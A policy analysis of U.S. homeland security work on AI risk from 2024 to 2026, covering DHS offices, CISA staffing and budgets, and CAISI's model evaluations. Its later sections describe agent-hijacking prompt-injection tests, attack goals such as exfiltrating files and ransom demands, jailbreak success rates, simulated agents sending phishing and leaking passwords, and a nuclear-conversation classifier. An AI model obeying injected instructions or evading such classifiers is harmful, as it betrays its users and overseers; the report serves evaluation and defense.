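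The office wanted the government to write standard questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". It also proposed a common framework for having outside experts test models before release and for reporting hazards afterwards. In October 2024, President Biden's national security memorandum on AI directed the Energy Department, DHS and the AI Safety Institute to plan classified evaluations of models' potential to worsen chemical and biological threats. The institute convened the TRAINS Taskforce the following month.

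The June 2026 order revived the idea of a common framework as a voluntary arrangement for companies to disclose their models to the government, but it defines a covered frontier model by cyber abilities alone. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank, urged the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities as well, so that officials would not miss those dangers. DualChem, the 2026 set of chemistry questions, is similar to the standard questions the office had in mind. Models refused its riskier questions no more often than the others, which suggests that their developers still had no effective common threshold.

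The office proposed criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that developers use for training. Callahan conceded that information already on the internet would be very hard to protect. She saw more promise in subscription databases, whose owners could check who their customers were before giving them access. The office wanted similar checks for high-risk design tools, and more oversight of laboratories that customers can use remotely. DHS could encourage these measures but could not use a report to require them. The checks would also burden honest researchers who use the same data.

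**Release and theft of models.** The office recommended protecting the weights of sensitive models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from leaks and theft. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security and AI has a similar aim. The office also wanted guidance on how much of a model's code and weights developers should publish. Callahan told Nover that she was more concerned about what information a model contained than about whether it was open. This seems to understate the difference between open and closed models, because a company that runs its own model can block a suspicious customer or fix a safeguard, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

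The safe harbor proposal would let people who reported a danger, including one they had created by accident, avoid civil or criminal prosecution. The idea has merit because fear of punishment gives people a reason to stay silent. Callahan acknowledged that it might require regulation, and the office could recommend such protection but not grant it.

The office wanted to add AI to the plan for carrying out the National Biodefense Strategy, to three existing national security memoranda, and to the threat information that federal agencies share with states and cities. Defense One reported that a DHS spokesperson promised the office would include AI in its own threat and risk assessments and in its planning and purchasing for other agencies. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 seven months after the report came out, and the administration soon proposed to close the office.

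### The end of the office

The administration's 2026 budget request, which reached Congress in May 2025, proposed dismantling the office and moving its work elsewhere in DHS. Callahan, who had left the department that year, objected in an opinion article in The Hill, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. Congress nevertheless agreed to the plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The 2026 funding law provides no separate money for the office and exempts it from a general ban on using the law's funds to reorganize the department.

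Coyle (2026) reported in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that the office no longer existed by May 2026. Its training program went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its radiation detectors to Customs and Border Protection. A civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary. Coyle thought both transfers made sense, noting that FEMA already ran much of the department's training, but expected the subject to lose influence within DHS. It is unclear which part of the department, if any, inherited the promise to include AI in threat assessments.

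The U.S. Code still described an office under an assistant secretary, and Coyle called on Congress to rewrite it. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have set the office's authorization to expire on February 28, 2027, according to Congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026).

Detection work has fared better. Congress told the Directorate to plan the next generation of biosurveillance, the systems that watch for biological threats, in its explanation of the funding bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*). According to Wilkinson's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), the Directorate asked companies in May 2026 how AI could improve these systems, and in September it opened a prize competition for AI methods of identifying biological threats.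 Both steps fit the weapons office's 2024 view that AI could help defenders as well as attackers. The Directorate has long tested detectors in New York and is considering sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle, building on its partnership with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

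## Homeland Security's work after the policy change of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The work DHS had finished, including the infrastructure guidelines and the report on weapons of mass destruction, stayed in place, but DHS no longer had to carry out the order's remaining tasks. Over the next two years, DHS closed its AI advisory board, CISA lost about a third of its staff, and the Directorate made biological threats one of its main priorities.

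### What lapsed and what survived

Agencies no longer had to assess the risks of AI in their infrastructure sectors every year, and DHS no longer had to keep a board of AI experts. White House officials no longer had to coordinate steps toward making the infrastructure guidelines mandatory.

The administration argued that the order burdened AI companies and held back innovation. That is a fair objection to the planned mandatory guidelines, which could have cost infrastructure companies money. It is a weaker reason for dropping the risk assessments, which federal agencies wrote and which did not require companies to change anything.

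Powers and duties set by statute survived. The Directorate could still hire national laboratories, and CISA could still issue directives to civilian agencies. The lead agencies still had to assess risks to their sectors, but this duty covers risks in general, whereas the order had required a separate assessment of AI. An agency could now fulfil it with a study of floods, sabotage and ordinary hacking that included only a paragraph on AI.

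### The advisory bodies

On the day of the revocation, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed every member of DHS's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and a focus on national security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Those dismissed included the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had begun investigating how Salt Typhoon, a China-backed hacking group, broke into nine American telecommunications companies.

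In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator told the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, that every president has a right to choose advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss the current ones without replacements ready. The senator also warned of delays to work that the law requires. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), someone who had served on or worked with the Directorate's committee predicted that new members would tell DHS what it wanted to hear. DHS closed that committee instead of appointing new members, so the prediction was never tested there.

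DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended eight bodies, effective March 7, 2025. They included the Directorate's committee, the AI Safety and Security Board, and the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which provided the legal framework for confidential talks with infrastructure companies. Trump had ordered officials in February to look for unnecessary committees. Friedman's *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (2025) reports that DHS said the eight had fulfilled their purpose.

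That explanation is plausible for the AI board. The order behind the board had been revoked, and the board had already produced its main work, the roles framework of November 2024. The framework suggests voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and government. At the water utility, for example, the company that built the monitor would have one set of duties and the utility another. But without the board, the group best placed to update the framework was gone. CISA still listed the framework in September 2025, but on a page that also listed the revoked order, so this is weak evidence that the framework was still policy.

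The explanation is much less convincing for the partnership council, since DHS later replaced it. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the new body, which has four types of council. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official who soon became the agency's acting director, had defended the change in February 2026. He said the old framework never explicitly focused on cybersecurity and left some operators without a clear place, while the new one would allow working groups on subjects such as the technology that runs industrial equipment.

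Industry's main complaint is that the new body lacks the old one's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that those protections had let executives discuss incidents with less fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Health-ISAC's members would benefit from such protection, but the complaint has some merit, because a utility that admits its AI monitor missed contamination may be giving its regulator evidence against it.

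### Guidance from CISA

CISA continued to publish voluntary guidance on AI. On January 14, 2025, six days before the revocation, CISA (2025) released a playbook on how companies, agencies and foreign partners could share information about AI threats. The playbook came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry and other governments. It did not depend on the revoked order, and it did not require companies to share anything.

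In May 2025 CISA, the NSA's AI Security Center and allied governments issued advice on protecting the data that organizations use to train and run AI. HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* describes this data as a vital part of the AI supply chain. The advice is directly relevant to data poisoning. Before retraining its monitor, for example, the water utility could check that nobody had altered the stored sensor readings.

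In December 2025, CISA and its Australian counterpart led another joint publication, this one on AI in industrial control systems. It advised operators to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether they need it for a given task, set up ways to govern and test it, and keep people able to oversee it. This advice applies to ordinary failures as well as attacks, since an operator who can override an AI monitor can step in whatever the cause of its error.

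By August 2026 federal agencies were also warning of an "active threat" to infrastructure from attackers using AI-generated scripts to exploit software flaws, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The warning is stronger evidence than the forecasts in the 2024 sector assessments because it concerns attacks already under way. It doesn't establish how common such attacks are or how many would have succeeded without AI. DHS's overdue guidance on assessing infrastructure risks was meant to address their likelihood.

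### The planned center for AI threats

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave DHS the task of advising companies on weaknesses and threats specific to AI, and called for CISA's incident response playbooks to cover AI systems. Under the plan, DHS would also work with the Commerce testing center and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center.

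Such centers already exist for sectors such as water, finance and health care. Members report threats and weaknesses to a central body, which warns the others. If one utility found hidden instructions for its AI assistant in a pump supplier's manual, the center could alert every other utility using that supplier. The new center would be the first dedicated to a technology instead of a sector, Cybersecurity Dive noted. It would span sectors because the same AI system may be in use at a hospital, a bank and a power company.

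In February 2026 the center was still a proposal. Andersen called it "a pre-decisional memo", with several options under consideration and no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating what companies already had. The center does not appear to have launched by December 2026.

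Andersen also hoped that a well-designed center would keep the industry from creating "a separate, parallel group". A private association, AI-ISAC, had already taken the name. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a center in Florida in October 2025. This center is not the one in the Action Plan.

The White House has since set up groups with similar aims. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software weaknesses. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organizations, AI companies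 and civil society. These groups may do some of the work intended for the DHS center, which could make the center less necessary.

Even a successful center would have trouble supplying the figures missing from the sector assessments, because members choose what to report. If attackers targeted the AI systems of 30 out of 1,000 utilities and one victim in five reported it, the center would count six attacks, and nobody could tell from that count whether the total was six or 30.

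A mandatory system could do better. Under a 2022 law, CISA has been writing a rule that will require infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. In February 2026 Andersen hoped to make an announcement about the rule within weeks, but *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was still finalizing it in September. Mandatory reports would still miss attacks that victims failed to notice, including evasion attacks that raise no alarm.

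### The Directorate's budget and priorities

The Directorate has fared better than CISA in Congress. The table is based mainly on *Homeland Security*, a summary of the 2026 funding bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The summary gives the bill's figures and how much they differ from the 2025 budget and the President's request, and the first two columns are calculated from these. The Directorate's 2027 figure comes from GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*, and CISA's comes from Greig.

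| | 2025 budget | 2026 request | 2026 bill | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Directorate | $741 million | $758 million | $831 million | $754 million |
| CISA | About $2.9 billion | About $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion | A cut of more than $700 million |

The 2026 bill would raise the Directorate's budget by 12 percent. It includes $48 million to restore research centers at nine universities, a program that DHS canceled in April 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, the administration prepared its 2027 request using temporary 2026 funding as the baseline, not the final 2026 law. The request was therefore not a response to the increase, although it looks like an attempt to reverse it.

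AI security is a small part of this budget. The 2026 request listed AI among the Directorate's main research areas, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*. For 2027, GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights* lists $73.9 million for research on cybersecurity, infrastructure and national resilience, including technology for AI security and assurance. That is about a tenth of the Directorate's request. The share for adversarial AI must be smaller, since the money also pays for work unrelated to AI.

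Biosurveillance has become one of the Directorate's top three priorities. Wilkinson reported that Julie Brewer, its deputy under secretary, promised "large investments" and new posts in the Directorate's advanced research agency in September 2026, but without a dollar figure. Brewer said the boxes in New York's subway typically hold about 16 detection technologies under test. Samuel Howerton, the Directorate's chief scientist, was concerned about careless scientists as well as malicious ones. Better detectors would help against both, whether or not an attacker had used AI to design the biological agent.

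Adding AI to these detectors would also give attackers a new target, because an algorithm that learns what normal air samples look like could be open to poisoning or evasion, much like the utility's water monitor. The Directorate's work on adversarial AI would be useful here, but the Directorate seems to have published no assessment of the subject since its 2023 study. CISA's September 2025 list included that study and no later one. However, the list does not cover all of the Directorate's work, and a later study could be classified or internal.

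Outsiders also have trouble finding out which AI systems DHS itself uses, and so which ones an attacker might target. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has not met even the administration's minimal standards for disclosing these systems.

### Staff and leaders at CISA

After Trump returned to office, CISA lost more than 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, through dismissals and departures. In *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*, Matishak and Smalley (2026) trace the cuts to Republican complaints that CISA's work against election disinformation singled out conservatives and infringed free speech. They also write that CISA's budget fell by billions, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 bill's cut from about $2.9 billion to $2.6 billion.

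The complaint about disinformation concerned only part of CISA's work, but the losses went well beyond that part. In August 2026 Democrats in Congress asked GAO to study how the losses had affected infrastructure protection, and GAO was deciding whether to take up the request. State and local officials and industry leaders had told one senator that CISA had become less responsive. IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) raised doubts about whether the smaller agency could carry out its tasks under the June 2026 order.

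The administration has since changed direction on hiring. Markwayne Mullin, who replaced Noem as Secretary, promised in June 2026 to refill about 600 posts and said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reported that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances by September. But the 2027 budget request proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions, and the Democrats' letter described confusion about the plan.

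The two plans may be more compatible than they look, because the administration could be filling some vacancies while abolishing others. A loss of just over 1,000 people, or one-third of the staff, would leave a little more than 2,000, and 600 recruits would bring the total to roughly 2,600. GovCIO Media & Research reported that CISA's 2026 budget could support up to 3,400 employees, though Mullin thought help from private partners would reduce the number needed. Removing 900 positions from 3,400 would leave 2,500. On these figures, CISA would remain well below its former size, and "half-staffed" would imply a need for more than 4,000 people, which neither plan provides.

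CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left at the end of the Biden administration. DHS removed the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, in February 2026 after a series of scandals, and Andersen took over. Sean Plankey, Trump's first nominee for the permanent post, withdrew in April after months of delay in the Senate.

Andersen has support from both parties. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) quotes the House Homeland Security Committee's Republican chairman praising his leadership and its top Democrat crediting him with stability after "a year of chaos". John Zangardi, a former DHS chief information officer, said morale had improved. But federal law generally limits acting directors to 210 days, and Andersen's term expired on September 24. An administrative change to his position allowed him to stay.

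Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that a confirmed director helps CISA compete for its priorities at the White House. He thought Trump's past hostility to the agency had made aides reluctant even to mention CISA to him. CISA's absence from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force is consistent with that view. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency already has relationships with those operators, even if the cuts have weakened those relationships.

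On November 9, 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to direct CISA. The nomination also allowed Andersen to continue as acting director. At his confirmation hearing, LoSapio avoided questions about CISA's budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*) and denied that the Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). A hold is a senator's objection that can delay a vote. If the Senate does not confirm LoSapio before it adjourns, Trump will have to nominate him again in January, when Democrats take control of the chamber.

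## Testing AI models with the national laboratories, 2024 to May 2026

A survey of infrastructure sectors depends on what owners know about the AI they use, and in 2024 most agencies had trouble finding that out. Testing the models themselves avoids part of this problem. A hospital, a bank and a water utility may all use the same language model, so a weakness that testers find in it matters to all three. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and testers can attack a copy in a laboratory without waiting for criminals to attack a real system. But these tests leave out context, such as what the utility has connected the model to.

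### The first agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

The Commerce Department's testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It would get access to major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

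In October the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum that divided the testing among several agencies. The institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, the most capable of their time, before their release. These tests had to cover whether a model could speed up the development of biological weapons (Center for Health Security, 2024). The institute's share of the work was unclassified, AIP reported, while the Energy Department took on nuclear risks and had to report on them to the president every year. According to Lawfare, the NSA was assigned cyber threats and DHS chemical and biological ones. By May 2026 the DHS weapons office, the most obvious place for that department's share, no longer existed.

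On November 20, 2024, the institute convened the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chaired, to coordinate this work. The other founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's AI office; the Energy Department; DHS, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten national laboratories that joined through the department: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

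The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members agreed to develop test methods, carry out red teaming (in which experts try to break a system) and produce joint "national security risk assessments". These assessments would go well beyond testing models, but the taskforce does not appear to have published any.

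The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI, to the taskforce (PNNL, 2024). Baweja said the taskforce could help determine, before a model's release, "what risks, if any" it might present. A psychologist is a sensible choice because how much a model helps people depends partly on how they use it.

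### A new name and mission

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The new list of duties, which MeriTalk published, kept most of the testing. The center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security.

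Under the list, the center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples left out system autonomy, a model's ability to act without human direction, which the 2024 memorandum had included. The center also took on a large new subject, foreign AI. It would compare American models with those of adversaries, follow the adoption of foreign models, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in them.

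The list also made the center an advocate for American industry. The center must guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. These duties give it a reason to prefer results that favor American models when it compares them with Chinese ones.

### How a pre-release evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement between the center and a developer. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, joint research, and work in classified settings.

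The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often including versions with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers provide these because the commercial version refuses many dangerous questions, and a refusal does not reveal whether the model could have answered. Testers use the altered versions to measure what the model can do and the commercial version to measure how well the safeguards work. The model's capabilities matter even if the safeguards are good, because an attacker might get around them or steal the model.

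Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of this access. Anthropic gave American and British government testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack against the unprotected version and then refine it as the company added defenses. It also supplied design documents, lists of known weaknesses, and its detection software's scores for each attempt. This access helps testers find weaknesses to fix, but ordinary attackers lack it, so a tester's success does not mean that a criminal would have succeeded in the same time.

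The American and British AI safety institutes conducted their first joint evaluation on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, during a limited period before its release on October 22, 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Engineers, scientists and subject specialists ran separate tests for each institute, covering the model's biological and hacking abilities, its skill at developing software and AI, and the strength of its safeguards. In December 2024 the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1 after a similar evaluation that did not cover safeguards. The White House memorandum, which appeared two days after Anthropic released its model, expanded pre-release testing that had already begun.

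The center can use TRAINS to bring in evaluators from other agencies for subjects that involve secrets. The Energy Department's role under the memorandum included maintaining classified and unclassified testing and arranging the secure transfer of models, according to the R Street Institute. Weapons specialists can then ask a model questions that they could not lawfully send to a company's public website.

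The testers report to the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both received the 2024 findings before releasing their models and were free to decide what to do with the findings. The announced terms give the center no power to delay a release.

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not say what counts as one evaluation, so the total could include tests of successive versions of the same model and does not show how many different models CAISI tested.

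### The agent hijacking tests

In January 2025 the center published tests of agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, again using the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* says the staff used AgentDojo, a public test system from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. AgentDojo simulates an office, a travel service, a messaging service and a bank. In each trial, the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions while doing an ordinary job. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

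The best of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. American and British testers then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, the best of which succeeded 81 percent of the time. The testers developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and scored them on tasks they had set aside, so that an attack could not score well merely by fitting the examples used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker would not need to know much about a victim's setup.

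The same upgraded model could therefore look fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on how hard the testers had tried. It resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did. A buyer who compared the two versions using only those attacks would have seen a real improvement but greatly overestimated the protection it gave.

The staff also added more harmful goals to the test, including running an unknown program and sending out all of a user's cloud files. The average success rate for one set of five goals was 57 percent, but the set included both sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing and deleting a user's files, then demanding a ransom. CAISI advised assessors to look at each goal separately and consider its impact, since a ransom attack that rarely succeeds could do far more damage than an email that is often sent.

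When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average hijacking rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. About a fifth of the cases resisted all 25 attempts, far more than would be expected if every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success. The probability of 25 failures in a row would then be 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion. Some combinations of task and attack must therefore be much harder than others, and repetition helps an attacker little with those. An assessor needs to know which tasks consistently resist attack as well as the average, because a utility could let its agent do those tasks and keep the rest for people.

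In a later public competition with a much larger sample, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest, and CAISI helped analyze it. Failure rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common, so testers can learn more from breaking a more resistant model.

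### The DeepSeek evaluations

The center published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models on September 30, 2025, in response to the administration's AI Action Plan. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions. Some benchmarks were public, and others came from the center's work with universities and federal agencies.

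CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also found that agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents based on leading American models. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

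The first of these security figures matters to a utility choosing an AI agent, but the utility can't calculate its risk from a ratio alone. Twelve times as likely could mean 6 percent instead of 0.5 percent, or 60 percent instead of 5 percent. The jailbreak figure is less informative about criminal use because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. In a 2026 assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI acknowledged that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. This is also true of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model in the American group. A low score on the jailbreak test still matters to a company that wants to offer the model to its customers.

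Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The data support his point about DeepSeek's security but don't establish that foreign models in general are insecure. The center found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese models it had tested. A buyer would do better to test each model than to judge it by its country of origin.

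CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. It called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. On one hacking benchmark, Kimi K2 scored 50.5 percent, against 36.7 for V3.1 and 65.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On another, Kimi K2 and V3.1 both scored 40 percent.

In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI published the results on May 1. These are five of the nine:

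| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

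The models' scores are close on the last three benchmarks but differ widely on the first two. The center built the first two itself and had not made PortBench public. It estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles.

To combine the results, the center borrowed a method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

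p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center fitted abilities and difficulties to the results, weighting the five subjects equally, and converted abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by more than 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

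On this measure DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The center's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. A company can choose which benchmarks it reports, and public questions may have been in a model's training data. But the eight-month figure is an average over five subjects that gives hacking no more weight than mathematics, so an official worried about hacking needs the separate hacking result.

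In 2025 the center found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35 percent less to use. In 2026, however, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The later result is some evidence that the center's duty to promote American AI did not determine what it reported.

### Nuclear knowledge and the detection tool

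The laboratories are hardest to replace in testing for nuclear risk. When a company asks its model how a weapon works, only someone who knows the correct answer can tell whether the reply is dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. The graders need security clearances and computers on which they may lawfully store the questions and replies. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has the knowledge, cleared staff and computers, as do the weapons laboratories it oversees.

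NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot program later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran until February 2025. In October 2024, six months after the testing began, the White House memorandum gave NNSA 120 days to build a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

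*Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, August 21, 2025) reported that, after a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic began work on a tool to detect dangerous conversations. The tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, like a spam filter. NNSA listed signs that distinguish weapons work from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and they used it to build the classifier.

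NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, which in turn had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic made changes in response. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

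These figures reveal something about the test. If every error was a missed dangerous prompt, then the share of dangerous prompts in the test, s, satisfies

s × 5.2% = 3.8%

so s is about 73 percent. With 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the same reasoning that applies to years without an attack, finding no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as 3 in 80, or nearly 4 percent. Real nuclear conversations are also mostly harmless, the reverse of the test, so even a low rate could produce many more false alarms than real cases.

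The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a portion of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about current events when nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. That is better evidence than the results on invented prompts, although testers who write alarming questions on purpose may be easier to catch than a patient spy. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real traffic. It also had a commercial interest in the tool's success, since it later cited the classifier among its past projects when it proposed further work with the Energy Department.

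Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that the classifier was needed. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a model cannot repeat a document it never had access to, but it might still help someone assemble scattered public facts or correct a mistake in their reasoning, and the classifier would then be useful. The results of NNSA's red teaming, which bear directly on this disagreement, are not public.

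### What outsiders cannot check

Some of this secrecy is justified, because if NNSA published the questions that Claude had answered correctly, it would confirm which answers were correct. But the secrecy means readers have to trust an agency that wanted a role in AI and a company that wanted government business. NNSA could reduce the need for that trust without revealing secrets, for example by publishing how many tests it ran and whether any result led Anthropic to change a model.

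Secrecy extended beyond nuclear matters. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the administration did not release the details of its agreements with developers and that TRAINS had not disclosed its benchmarks. Outsiders could see the results of only a small fraction of the 40 or more evaluations.

The public could learn the most about the earliest tests. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs to more than 40 pages and includes the instructions for the program that graded answers about its safeguards, so other researchers could criticize the method or repeat parts of it. After the center changed its name, its published reports on DeepSeek and Kimi used American models mainly for comparison, because the Action Plan told it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and because companies share unreleased models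 in confidence. As a result, the public learned more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of the American models that most American hospitals and utilities were more likely to buy.

### Ability without likelihood or intent

Testing a model does not show who would attack or how often, information that the 2024 sector assessments also lacked. One could object that the government has replaced assessments that could not rank risks with tests that are not designed to rank them.

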